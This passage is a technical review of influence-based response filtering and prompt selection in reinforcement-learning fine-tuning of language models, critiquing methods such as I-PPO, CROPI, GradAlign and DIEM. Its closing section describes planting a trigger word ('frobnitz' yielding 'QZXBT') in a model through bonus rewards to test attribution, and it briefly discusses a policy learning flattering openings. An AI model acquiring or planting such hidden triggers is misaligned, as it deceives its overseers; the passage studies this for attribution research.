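In each round, IIF discarded the responses with negative scores, about half of the 256. This halved the optimization time, which cut the time for a round from 88 seconds to 45. IIF also needed fewer rounds.

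| Result with IIF | Rounds, compared with PPO | Time, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Performance comparable to PPO's | 33% | 17% |
| Convergence to a higher reward | 49% | 25% |

The second row shows the fourfold speedup that Hu and colleagues emphasize. It combines two savings of about a factor of two. The first is in optimization time, which any filter that discards half the responses, even at random, would halve in this task. The second is in the number of rounds, and only this one depends on good scores. With long responses, the first saving would nearly disappear and the speedup would be closer to twofold.

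These runs used Adam, which makes the individual scores harder to trust, although the filter evidently still helped.

### RINSE on the same task

Liu and colleagues used the same base model and reward classifier, but with smaller rounds of 64 responses. They trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They applied RINSE to windows of two rounds.

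RINSE's backward pass normally needs a Hessian-vector product at every gradient step, which is expensive for a language model. Liu and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton approximation. This keeps the part of the curvature that depends on first derivatives of the network and drops the part that depends on second derivatives. In its simplest form, each sample contributes the matrix $gg^\top$, where $g$ is a gradient, and multiplying that matrix by a vector $U$ gives

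$$(gg^\top)\,U = g\,(g \cdot U).$$

If $g = (3, 1)$ and $U = (1, 2)$, the inner product is 5 and the result is (15, 5). The calculation never needs anything larger than a gradient. However, a matrix of this form can't represent downward curvature, which PPO's loss can have.

With this approximation, a training step took about 1.5 times as long as in standard PPO. Averaged over three seeds, RINSE still reduced test toxicity more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. It must have needed fewer than a quarter as many steps as standard PPO.

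The comparison with IIF is limited because Liu and colleagues gave both filters a discard ratio of 10%, so that they would remove similar amounts of data. IIF had discarded about half the responses in the original experiment, and much of its speedup came from doing so. At 10%, IIF was only slightly faster than standard PPO. A fairer test would let each method use its own best discard ratio.

A policy can also become less toxic by writing bland or repetitive text. Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing RINSE with a baseline at the same level of toxicity. They measured fluency by perplexity under GPT-2 Large, where a lower value means the text is more predictable to that model. The median was 43.4 ± 2.6 for RINSE and 50.5 ± 5.3 for the baseline. RINSE's text also had a larger share of distinct two-word sequences, 0.79 against 0.72. The perplexity difference is within the noise, but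 neither measure shows a drop in quality.

Both experiments differ greatly from current RLHF. GPT-Neo is a small model from 2021, the responses were 30 tokens long, and the reward came from a classifier built for a narrow task instead of a model trained on comparisons between responses. The test measure is also questionable. Both groups sensibly scored the test responses with a second classifier, in case the policy had only learned to exploit the first one's errors. However, the second classifier comes from a toolkit for Danish, and the text was English. Agreement between the two classifiers is still some evidence of lower toxicity, but the exact test figures deserve little weight.

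### I-PPO and the validation gradient

IIF judges responses by the policy's own advantages. I-PPO judges them by human-preferred solutions. In each round, Shu and colleagues compute the direction in which supervised training on a validation set of $m$ such solutions would move the policy:

$$v = \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_j).$$

Each solution $y_j$ includes the written reasoning as well as the final answer. The policy then writes eight responses to each of 64 questions, and each response gets the score $I_i = g_i \cdot v$, where $g_i$ is the direction of its PPO update. I-PPO discards responses with negative scores and gives each of the others the weight

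$$w_i = \frac{I_i}{\text{mean score of the responses kept}}.$$

If four responses score 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, the last one goes and the others get weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

Shu and colleagues chose PPO over GRPO because the advantages within a GRPO group depend on one another.

They tested I-PPO on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions in mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. The table shows the percentage of all responses that were correct, with standard errors, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT is the supervised fine-tuned model.

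| Model | SFT | GRPO | PPO | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 39.3 | 39.7 ± 1.2 | 40.3 ± 0.9 | 46.1 ± 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 | 61.3 ± 1.2 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 68.4 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6 | 61.1 ± 1.4 | 59.1 ± 1.0 | 69.9 ± 1.0 |
| Phi-3-4B | 65.4 | 68.9 ± 1.4 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 73.4 ± 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 33.0 | 51.1 ± 1.1 | 55.7 ± 0.5 | 68.3 ± 1.4 |

These are large gains over PPO, from 6 to 13 percentage points. The gains were smaller when the most common of several answers counted as the model's answer. By that measure, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.8%.

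Across three datasets and three measures of accuracy, I-PPO was significantly better in 36 of 45 comparisons. When the same test is applied to the published figures for PPO, I-PPO is significantly better in all 15 comparisons on the share of correct responses and in 13 of 15 on whether the most common answer is correct, but in only 8 of 15 on whether at least one response is correct. I-PPO therefore mostly makes the policy more consistent on problems that it could already sometimes solve.

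The standard errors come from five runs of each trained model, so they appear to measure noise in testing rather than differences between training seeds. A lucky training run could therefore look like a significant improvement. Luck is unlikely to explain gains in nearly every setting, but the significance of any single gain is overstated.

Scoring takes 0.12 seconds per response, or about a minute for a full buffer of 512. The time per step falls later in training because more responses get negative scores and drop out. Training ends when no response has a positive score, and the whole run takes less time than PPO.

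### Attribution or access to reference solutions?

I-PPO may beat PPO because its scores identify responses that would harm the policy, or because the validation gradient gives the policy information that PPO never receives during reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO learn only from a reward for the final answer, whereas I-PPO also uses complete worked solutions in every round. Shu and colleagues took these solutions from a dataset's validation split or, where there was none, from a random 10% of the training data.

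The weighting makes the second explanation more plausible. Multiplying each update by its score gives a total proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{kept } i} (g_i \cdot v)\, g_i,$$

which pulls the update towards $v$. Suppose three responses have the update directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the reference solutions point towards (2, 1). PPO would average the three and move along (0, 1). I-PPO discards the third response, whose score is −2, and weights the other two by 2 and 1. Its update points along (2, 1), exactly where supervised training on the reference solutions would have taken the policy.

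In real updates, the policy's responses rarely cover every direction that the solutions point to. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering in general as a problem in which the target data set the desired direction and the training samples determine which directions are available. The ideal update is the available one closest to the target gradient. Keeping every sample above a threshold, as I-PPO does, approximates this update with little compute but ignores redundancy between samples.

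At one extreme of their framework, every direction is available, and the method reduces to ordinary training on the target data alone. They call this the Target-Only Update, and the I-PPO experiments lack it as a control. A fair version would train the same initial fine-tuned model on the validation solutions, with as many updates as I-PPO makes. Another would run PPO with an added supervised loss on those solutions, with its weight tuned as carefully as I-PPO's settings. If such a control matched I-PPO, access to the solutions would explain the gain, whereas if I-PPO still did better, filtering would be contributing something beyond that access.

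The existing baselines don't settle this. The SFT model is the starting point for reinforcement learning, so comparing against it doesn't show what more training on the validation solutions would have achieved. On Rho-1B, discarding half the responses at random did worse than I-PPO, which rules out a benefit from smaller buffers alone, but a random filter doesn't use the solutions either. Halving the validation set reduced performance somewhat, which is consistent with both explanations. Removing the weights, the part of I-PPO that most resembles supervised training, reduced performance on all five models.

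Even if a filter clearly outperformed the Target-Only Update, that would not prove that the discarded responses were harmful. A small set of reference solutions gives a noisy gradient, and restricting the update to directions supported by many responses removes some of that noise. Suppose an update based on all the responses has a squared error of 5, and the gradient from a single reference solution has a variance of 1,000. Training directly on 100 solutions then gives an error of 10, which is worse than using all the responses, while training on 1,000 gives an error of 1, which is better. A filter can beat both methods by combining a useful direction from the solutions with a stable set of updates from the responses. *Dr. Post-Training* calls this regularization, and it requires no judgement about what any response taught the policy.

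A further control would keep the filter but compute $v$ from the policy's own correct responses instead of the worked solutions. PPO could already learn from those responses, so any remaining gain would have to come from the selection.

### Does I-PPO remove unfaithful reasoning?

Shu and colleagues argue that the scores identify responses that reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, which an outcome reward can't detect. In one example, a reader is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The response, which scored −0.0008, subtracts 90 from 60, gets −30 pages, then divides the remaining 120 pages by 30 to reach the correct answer of 4 hours.

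To measure this more broadly, they had GPT-4o label every correct mathematics response as sound or as one of three kinds of flawed reasoning. A "false positive" reached the right answer through wrong steps, and a "shortcut" had correct steps but left out important ones. The third kind, nonsensical reasoning, was rare. The table gives the percentages of correct responses labeled "false positive" and "shortcut".

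| Model | False positive, negative scores | False positive, positive scores | Shortcut, negative scores | Shortcut, positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 9.1 | 3.6 | 30.4 | 18.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 28.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.7 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 13.1 |
| Phi-3-4B | 1.9 | 0.6 | 23.1 | 10.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.1 | 0.8 | 27.3 | 11.4 |

For every model, both labels were more common among responses with negative scores. The scores are clearly related to something about how a response is written.

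Most of the flagged responses are shortcuts, though, and a shortcut is not necessarily unfaithful. Reasoning is unfaithful when the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer, which is hard to judge from the text alone. One response labelled a shortcut answered a problem about a shop with 14 cats and a cat-to-dog ratio of 2 to 3. It restated the ratio and concluded that there were 21 dogs, which many teachers would accept.

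The same pattern would appear if the scores favored the style of the reference solutions. If those solutions spell out every step, making them more likely also makes step-by-step writing more likely, so terse responses will tend to score lower even when they are sound. Shu and colleagues found supporting evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks responses into a small number of recurring features. The leading features of positively scored responses included arithmetic written out step by step and a final answer on its own line in the required format. The leading features of negatively scored responses included very short calculations, although several of these features also involved real mistakes with percentages and ratios.

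The false positives are better evidence, because a wrong step is wrong whatever the style of the solution. They are also rare, so labelling errors matter more. GPT-4o agreed with human judgement on 93 of 100 responses, but because most responses are sound, a judge who called every response sound would also agree fairly often. In three of the four disagreements shown in the paper, GPT-4o had labelled a sound solution as a false positive. If it makes that mistake more often with terse solutions, style could account for part of this difference too.

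Shortening the reference solutions without changing their logic would help distinguish the two explanations. The same responses should still score badly if the scores track bad reasoning, but terse responses should start to score well if the scores track style.

### Recollection effects from logged responses

None of these filters estimates a full recollection effect. In principle, one could estimate it from logs, because RLHF with fixed prompts and a frozen reward model meets Rege's action-only condition.

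The KL penalty need not break this condition, even though it is part of the reward and depends on the policy's own probabilities, because anyone who has the changed policy can recompute it. The solution is to log only the reward model's raw score and treat the penalty as part of the update rule. The value function and the advantages also change with the learner, so they need the same treatment. Overlap holds as long as sampling can produce any token, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, which used a temperature of 1 and excluded no tokens. It could fail under the common practice of sampling only from the most likely tokens, because the changed policy might choose a token that the original policy had excluded.

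The difficulty is the size of the importance weights, which multiply together a probability ratio for every token. If every token is 1% more likely under the changed policy, a response of 500 tokens has a weight of

$$1.01^{500} \approx 145.$$

If every token is 1% less likely, the weight is 0.0066. Two responses from nearly identical policies could differ in weight by a factor of 22,000.

This example is deliberately extreme, because the ratios usually vary in both directions and partly cancel. Suppose instead that each token's ratio averages 1 under the original policy, with a standard deviation of $s$. Over $N$ tokens, the average squared weight is then about

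$$e^{N s^2},$$

which is also roughly the number of logged runs that provide as much information as one new run. A full recollection effect needs the product over every response in every later round, so $N$ grows quickly.

| Later data included | Tokens | Logged runs per new run, $s = 0.01$ | Logged runs per new run, $s = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response of 500 tokens | 500 | 1.05 | 1.0005 |
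| One round of the IIF detoxification task | 7,680 | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| One round of 512 responses, 500 tokens each | 256,000 | About $10^{11}$ | 1.3 |
| The remaining 108 rounds of the IIF detoxification task | 829,440 | About $10^{36}$ | 2.3 |

The answer depends heavily on $s$. Removing one response from a large buffer might change later probabilities by far less than 1%, so the weights could stay manageable for a while. Removing a whole group of responses, which is more useful for tracing a behaviour, would change them more. The difference between two policies can also grow from round to round.

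With only one log of a training run, the estimate is noisy even for the better entries in the table. Limiting the correction to the next round or two, as in Rege's truncated version, would keep the weights smaller but ignore later changes in the data. Capping large weights would also reduce the noise, but it would add bias. The correction looks feasible for short responses and short windows, but for long chains of reasoning over a full run, collecting new responses is probably the only reliable way to measure the effect.

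### Better training and better explanation

The evidence for IIF, RINSE and I-PPO on language models is mostly that they improve training, which doesn't establish that their scores explain what the policy has learned.

Suppose 20 of the 256 responses in a buffer share a flaw that teaches the policy a bad habit, and a filter discards 128 responses, including 14 of the flawed ones. The filter has removed 70% of the flawed responses and only 48% of the others, so the next policy will probably be better. But only 11% of the discarded responses contain the flaw, so a developer who picked one of them and blamed it for the habit would be wrong about nine times in ten. Similarly, in the I-PPO results for LLaMA-3-8B, about 70% of the correct mathematics responses with negative scores had no flaw that GPT-4o could identify.

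The results also depend on the target. Suppose the reward model prefers answers that begin by praising the question, and the policy learns to begin that way. The responses that taught it this have high rewards, so a filter based on $f^{\text{seq}}$ will tend to keep them. Training will look successful when measured by reward, and the list of harmful responses will omit the ones that caused the behaviour. Finding them would require a different target, such as the log-probability of the flattering opening. Even then, the scores could be misleading. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause and found that ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no target, rivalled the best targeted method.

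Some ways of improving a filter make it less useful as an explanation. *Dr. Post-Training* selects a separate subset of samples for each layer of the network, and reports better results than methods that keep or discard whole samples. A response might be used to train the third layer but not the twentieth, so the selection no longer shows whether the response as a whole was good or bad for the policy.

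## Estimating which prompts are worth training on

Response filters such as I-PPO can act only after the policy has generated its responses. Prompt selection happens before generation, so it can also save generation time. But a prompt is harder to score than a response, because it can be used again in any later round and has no gradient until the current policy has generated responses to it.

### The influence of a prompt

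Let $J_x(\theta)$ be the expected reward of the policy's responses to prompt $x$. With rewards of 0 or 1, this is the prompt's pass rate, the probability that a response is correct. A small training step on $x$ moves the parameters along $\nabla J_x$, so it changes the expected reward on another prompt $x'$ in proportion to

$$I(x, x') = \nabla J_x(\theta) \cdot \nabla J_{x'}(\theta), \qquad \nabla J_x(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big).$$

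This is TracIn applied to a whole prompt. It describes the effect of one training step with the current policy, not the effect of deleting the prompt and retraining.

The pass rate accounts for part of this influence. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the responses in a GRPO group are correct. Substituting the group's advantages into the gradient gives

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\Big(\underset{\text{correct}}{\text{mean}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \underset{\text{wrong}}{\text{mean}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big).$$

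*Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) derives a prompt's influence as the product of two factors. The first depends on the pass rate. In a group of eight responses, it is 0.5 when four are correct and 0.33 when one or seven are. The second is the inner product of the prompt's update direction with the target's gradient, which can be positive or negative. Suppose this inner product is −2 for a prompt with four correct responses and +3 for a prompt with one. Their influences are then −1 and about +1, so a rule that prefers pass rates near 50% would choose the harmful prompt.

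Cosine similarity instead divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients, which removes the pass-rate factor and keeps only the direction. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *GradAlign* that with rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO's normalized gradient points on average in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. They also give a counterexample with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, so the result doesn't carry over in general to other rewards, such as scores from a reward model.

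### Reusing the initial model's responses

An exact influence score needs new responses to every prompt whenever the policy changes. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* avoids this with a method called CROPI, which generates responses only once:

1. Before training, the initial model $\pi_0$ writes $K$ responses to every prompt, and a program checks them.
2. At the start of each stage, CROPI estimates every prompt's gradient under the current policy from these old responses.
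3. It compresses the gradients with sparse projection and computes each prompt's cosine similarity to the average gradient of a validation set.
4. It selects the top 10% of prompts, trains on them with GRPO for 100 or 200 steps, and starts the next stage by scoring all the prompts again.

The gradient estimate in step 2 is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t \rho_{k,t}\,\hat A_k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid x, y_{k,<t}), \qquad \rho_{k,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid x, y_{k,<t})}{\pi_0(y_{k,t}\mid x, y_{k,<t})}.$$

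This is PPO's probability ratio with the initial model as the old policy. CROPI applies it to each token separately because multiplying the ratios across a whole response would be very unstable. The estimate therefore doesn't account for how likely the current policy is to produce the text before each token. The advantages also still come from the initial model's responses.

When there are several validation sets, CROPI ranks the prompts on each set $j$ and adds up the reciprocals of the ranks:

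$$U(x) = \sum_j \frac{1}{\text{rank}_j(x)}.$$

A prompt that ranks first on one set and 10,000th on another scores 1.0001, while one that ranks third on both scores 0.67. The rule therefore favours prompts that are excellent for one benchmark over prompts that are good for all of them.

### CROPI's results up to 7 billion parameters

The experiments used 47,000 mathematics problems and three models. The validation sets contained up to 100 problems from each targeted benchmark, and the reported results exclude those problems. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on the full dataset needed 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI. The table gives that model's average accuracy in percent.

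| Prompts used | When chosen | Targeted, 500 steps | Targeted, 1,000 steps | Other benchmarks, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 68.04 | 69.42 | 27.06 |
| By pass rate | Once | 68.35 | 69.26 | 27.87 |
| By $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate | Once | 68.31 | 69.07 | 26.52 |
| By influence | Once | 68.56 | 68.70 | 26.28 |
| At random | Every stage | 67.29 | 68.04 | – |
| By influence (CROPI) | Every stage | 69.49 | 70.26 | 29.60 |

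After 600 steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CROPI scored 58.63% on the targeted benchmarks and 59.66% on the others, compared with 57.44% and 56.74% when trained on the full dataset. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, CROPI gained 0.8 points on the targeted benchmarks and lost 0.1 on the others.

CROPI mostly speeds up training. Within 2,000 steps on the first model, its best targeted accuracy was 71.05%, less than a percentage point above standard GRPO's 70.17%.

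Choosing prompts by influence only once did no better than choosing them by pass rate, so CROPI's advantage could come from better scores, from choosing again at every stage, or from both. Changing prompts often can't be the whole explanation, because CROPI also beat the random baseline. But that baseline apparently drew some prompts that the initial model always or never solved, which CROPI excludes. Comparing CROPI with re-selection by pass rate at every stage, which nobody tested, or with a random draw from only the prompts that the initial model solved some of the time, would show how much the gradients contribute.

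CROPI chose prompts that the policy had recently learned to solve and could still get wrong, rather than simply choosing prompts of medium difficulty. Among the 100 highest-scoring prompts for MATH, a set of competition problems, the current policy's pass rate rose from 75% to 87% over training, while the initial model's pass rate on the chosen prompts fell from 75% to about 53%.

Topic also matters. With GSM8K as the validation set, the share of the top 100 that came from GSM8K's own training problems rose from 71% to 99%. A plain text-similarity search might find many of the same prompts with far less computation, but it wasn't among the baselines.

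### When the policy drifts from the initial model

The most obvious failure is on prompts that the initial model always or never solved. Their old responses all have zero advantage, and no ratio can correct that. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only about 19,000 of the 47,000 prompts could be scored. A problem that was too hard at first may later become ideal for training, but CROPI will never select it based on its gradient.

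Prompts with mixed results have a milder version of this problem. If the initial model solved a prompt once in eight attempts, that one correct response represents every correct solution, including methods the policy learned later. Yang and colleagues make the same objection to old responses in general, because new behaviour may not appear in them.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* relies on the policy staying close to the initial model and reports that the KL divergence usually stays below 0.1. If this is an average per token, as GRPO's penalty normally is, the policy can still drift far from the initial model. Even at 0.01 per token, a typical 500-token response from the current policy is about 150 times as likely under that policy as under the initial model.

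The paper tested the approximation on 50 problems after 200 training steps. For 40 of them, the cosine similarity between the gradients from old and new responses was above 0.6. But when the other problems were ranked by gradient similarity to each one, the rankings from old and new responses shared only 28.8% of their top 10%, compared with about 10% by chance. The second result is more relevant because CROPI selects by rank. The test also favoured the approximation, because both models had mixed results on all 50 problems and CROPI keeps using the old responses for up to 800 more steps.

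Drift may not explain all of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues scored the same prompts twice, each time with new responses from the same model. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per prompt, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. The test at 200 steps used eight responses per prompt. Comparing scores from two independent sets of new responses at 200 steps would show how much disagreement to expect without drift.

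### New responses in every selection round

Yang and colleagues' method, GradAlign, avoids drift by generating new responses. Every ten training steps, the policy typically generates 16 responses to each of 5,120 candidate problems and to each validation problem. GradAlign then trains on the quarter of the candidates whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity to the average validation gradient, using 128 responses per problem.

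They tested it on three kinds of difficult training data. In the first, half the problems gave random rewards, whether or not the answer was correct. In the second, only 12% of the problems came from the target task, a number puzzle called Countdown. The third was a large collection of questions from the web. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out tests.

| Training data | GradAlign | Similarity to other training problems | Pass rate nearest 50% | Random |
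|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half with random rewards | 44.4 | 39.1 | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| 12% from the target task | 34.0 | 28.2 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| Web questions | 47.1 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 |

The first row shows how badly a pass-rate rule can fail. A problem rewarded by coin toss has a pass rate near 50%, so the rule treats it as ideal. Such corrupted problems made up 82% of the rule's initial choices, compared with 18% of GradAlign's, because random rewards give gradients with no consistent direction, which rarely align with the validation gradient. Yang and colleagues designed this test to expose the weakness. Such extreme corruption is probably uncommon, so the much smaller gain on web questions is a better guide to ordinary data.

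The GradAlign experiments also included training directly on the validation problems, the kind of control that the I-PPO experiments lacked. This did better than GradAlign on the benchmark those problems came from but worse on the other tests, so GradAlign's benefit on the other tests didn't come only from access to the validation set.

### Scoring examples against the training data

Because a validation set isn't always available, Tan and colleagues use the training reward as the target. Their 2025 estimator, RFT-Inf, approximates an example's leave-one-out effect on the final training reward. To avoid retraining, they trace the removal backwards through optimization and approximate the difference between adjacent steps. The resulting score measures how well an example's gradient aligns with the average gradient of all training samples. They report higher rewards and faster convergence.

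This target assumes that most of the training data are good. In the GradAlign experiment with random rewards, 33.5% of the problems chosen by their similarity to other training problems were corrupted at the start and 47.5% after 100 steps, almost the same as when choosing at random.

A later method from the same group makes the calculation at every step. In Dynamic Important Example Mining (DIEM), Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning*, ask how much the reward on the current batch would change if one sample were left out of the update. Their estimate is

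$$I_i = \eta\, g_i \cdot g_B, \qquad g_B = \sum_j g_j.$$

They then choose weights $w_i$ that maximize $\sum_i w_i I_i$ while keeping the weighted update the same length as the original, and set any negative weights to zero.

DIEM's average accuracy on text-only mathematics was 1.7 to 3.4 points above GRPO's on four models. On visual reasoning, it gained 2.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Training took 71.2 hours instead of 70.3. Replacing the influence scores with pass rates lowered accuracy on visual mathematics problems from 58.0% to 53.2%, and replacing them with distance from the median pass rate lowered it to 54.9%.

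It is hard to see how the influence scores could produce these gains. The quantity DIEM maximizes is

$$\sum_i w_i I_i = \eta\,\Big(\sum_i w_i g_i\Big)\cdot g_B,$$

the inner product of the weighted update with the original one. Among all updates of a given length, the original update itself has the largest inner product with $g_B$. For example, two samples with gradients (3, 1) and (1, −2) have a total of (4, −1) and scores of 11 and 6, leaving out $\eta$. Equal weights give 17. Dropping the second sample and lengthening the first to compensate gives only 14.3. With exact gradients, the best weighting changes nothing.

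The published weights do change, moving from easy samples to hard ones during training. The implementation must therefore depart from the formula, perhaps by using approximate gradients. The low overhead is also hard to explain, because the paper treats per-sample gradients as a by-product of training, but ordinary training keeps only their sum. DIEM may well improve accuracy, but its results are weak evidence for influence scores until someone explains where the unequal weights come from.

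### Difficulty and hidden states

Difficulty-based rules need no gradients, but their benefits are uncertain. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared uniform GRPO with eight methods that select or reweight responses using signals such as pass rate, reward variance and advantage size. On a 7-billion-parameter model, with 12 seeds per method, uniform GRPO raised accuracy by 7.76 points, and none of the eight methods clearly improved on that. Their averages were within about a point of one another.

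The study didn't include influence methods, but it shows how easily a gain of one or two points can mislead. In a separate comparison of nine configurations, leaving out the logic benchmarks and weighting the rest towards mathematics changed the ranking so much that the old and new ranks had a correlation of −0.33. All eight methods in the study acted after generation, so they couldn't reduce generation time.

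Jiang and colleagues' method does save generation time. It starts with a few responses to each prompt and generates more only for prompts whose rewards vary most. It matched GRPO with up to 2.3 times fewer responses in mathematics and 1.49 times fewer in coding, without a pool of initial responses or a validation set.

Other methods look inside the model before training starts. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, have the model write one response to each prompt and measure how far its internal state moves between the start and end of the reasoning:

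$$q(x) = \lVert h_{\text{end}}(x) - h_{\text{start}}(x)\rVert.$$

SHIFT picks prompts that have a large $q$ and differ from those already chosen. It needs correct answers only for the chosen prompts. Trained on seven problems selected from 350, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 62.7% on held-out MATH problems, compared with 53.7% for random choices and 66.0% for all 350. The held-out set had only 150 problems, so the model trained on SHIFT's selection got just four more right than the one trained on the next-best rule's.

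Wu and colleagues also trained separately on each of ten prompts, the five with the largest $q$ and the five with the smallest. Accuracy rose by 12.6 to 17.7 points with the high-$q$ prompts and by 2.3 to 12.0 points with the low-$q$ prompts. This is a small test of extreme cases, but it compares the score with the results of training on individual prompts, which the CROPI and GradAlign experiments don't do.

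Scoring a prompt may not require even one full response. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) scores only the opening tokens, which reduces scoring compute by a factor of 3.7 to 9.1 compared with SHIFT, and it had the best average accuracy in three of six settings. But whether high or low internal scores indicate useful prompts can vary by model. *CircuitLens* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model learned more from problems with low scores, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned more from those with high scores. On a narrow set of olympiad problems, selection made no detectable difference.

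### Comparing the methods under equal compute

No published study appears to compare influence with these lower-compute rules at equal total compute, including the compute used to generate the initial responses. On clean mathematics data, existing results don't show that influence would perform better.

CROPI's reported speedup in time is 2.17, about what remains of the 2.66 after accounting for the time spent on gradients and scoring. This figure therefore seems to leave out the time needed to generate the initial responses, which the paper regards as necessary for any selection method. Each training step generates eight responses to each of 128 prompts, or 1,024 in total. If the initial model also writes eight responses to each of the 47,000 prompts, it generates 376,000, about the same number as 367 training steps. A step takes about 94 seconds, and generation probably accounts for between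 half and nine-tenths of that, so the initial responses would take roughly 5 to 9 hours on the same machine.

Standard GRPO reached 69.34% after 24 hours. CROPI was at 68.65% after 12 hours and 69.73% after 18, so it passed GRPO's score after about 16. Including the time to generate the initial responses raises this to between 21 and 25 hours, which removes most or all of the saving. This extra time matters less in a longer run, or if developers reuse the responses for several runs. Selecting prompts once by pass rate did as well as selecting them once by influence. It needs the same responses but none of the gradient calculations, which take 1.2 hours per stage.

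GradAlign's extra compute is easier to count because the method generates new responses throughout. Its standard setting generates about 52% more responses, and Yang and colleagues estimate that it uses 65% more compute. A fair comparison would give the baseline that much more training. On the web questions, the extra training might not have helped random selection, whose accuracy on mathematics competitions began to fall after 120 steps. With random rewards, GradAlign beat the pass-rate rule by 29 points, and more training on mostly corrupted problems would be unlikely to close that gap.

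## Whether attribution finds the rollouts that caused a behaviour

Researchers usually judge filters and prompt selectors by how well the resulting policy performs. To judge whether a method correctly explains a behaviour, we need to know the cause already. The LDS test of RL-IF removes random subsets of the training data and checks whether the scores predict the results on average, without using a behaviour whose cause is known. A method could pass that test and still miss the few rollouts that caused an unusual behaviour.

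### A planted trigger word

Nautiyal created a behaviour with a known cause by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The model first went through 200 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 10 examples, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy already writes, and otherwise there would have been almost nothing to reward.

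Training then ran for 1,000 GRPO steps, each with 16 new responses in four groups. In the first 200 steps, each response had a 50% chance of being eligible for a bonus reward of 8, and an eligible response received the bonus if it contained QZXBT. The roughly 1,500 responses that received it are the known cause. BehaviorTrace, the software built around this experiment, measures how well attribution methods find them.

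To check that these responses matter, Nautiyal retrained without them in an earlier set of runs with similar settings, and tested on 20 prompts that contained frobnitz but didn't ask for QZXBT. The share of answers containing QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing the same number of other responses at random didn't change it on any seed. The smallest drop is three answers out of 20, which could be noise by itself. But the share fell on all three seeds and never changed with random removal, which is fairly good evidence that the bonus strengthened the habit.

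The warm-up also contributed. On the first seed, about 65% of answers still contained QZXBT after the removal. The earlier runs gave the bonus throughout training instead of only in the first 200 steps, and they came before the checks that later caught a run that mixed data from two training attempts. The removal test therefore supports the general mechanism, but Nautiyal didn't repeat it on the responses that the attribution methods had to find.

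### Ranking steps by gradient size alone

The first test scores each training step as a whole, so all 16 responses in a step share one score. Nautiyal compressed each step's full gradient to 65,536 numbers with CountSketch and compared it with the gradient for producing QZXBT. If 1,500 responses received the bonus, precision is the share of the 1,500 highest-scoring responses that received it.

The targeted methods were cosine similarity, a simplified TRAK, and TracInCP, which is a version of TracIn that uses saved checkpoints. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the steps by the length of their gradients, without using a target.

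| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Local buffer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Chance, all steps | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Chance, early steps with a gradient | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
| Best possible with one score per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

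The three targeted methods score more than four times chance, but the scores mostly reflect when the bonus was available. They are weak evidence that the methods can identify which responses received it. Gradient size, which contains no information about QZXBT, beat all three on two of the three seeds, and a random choice among the early steps would have beaten every method on every seed.

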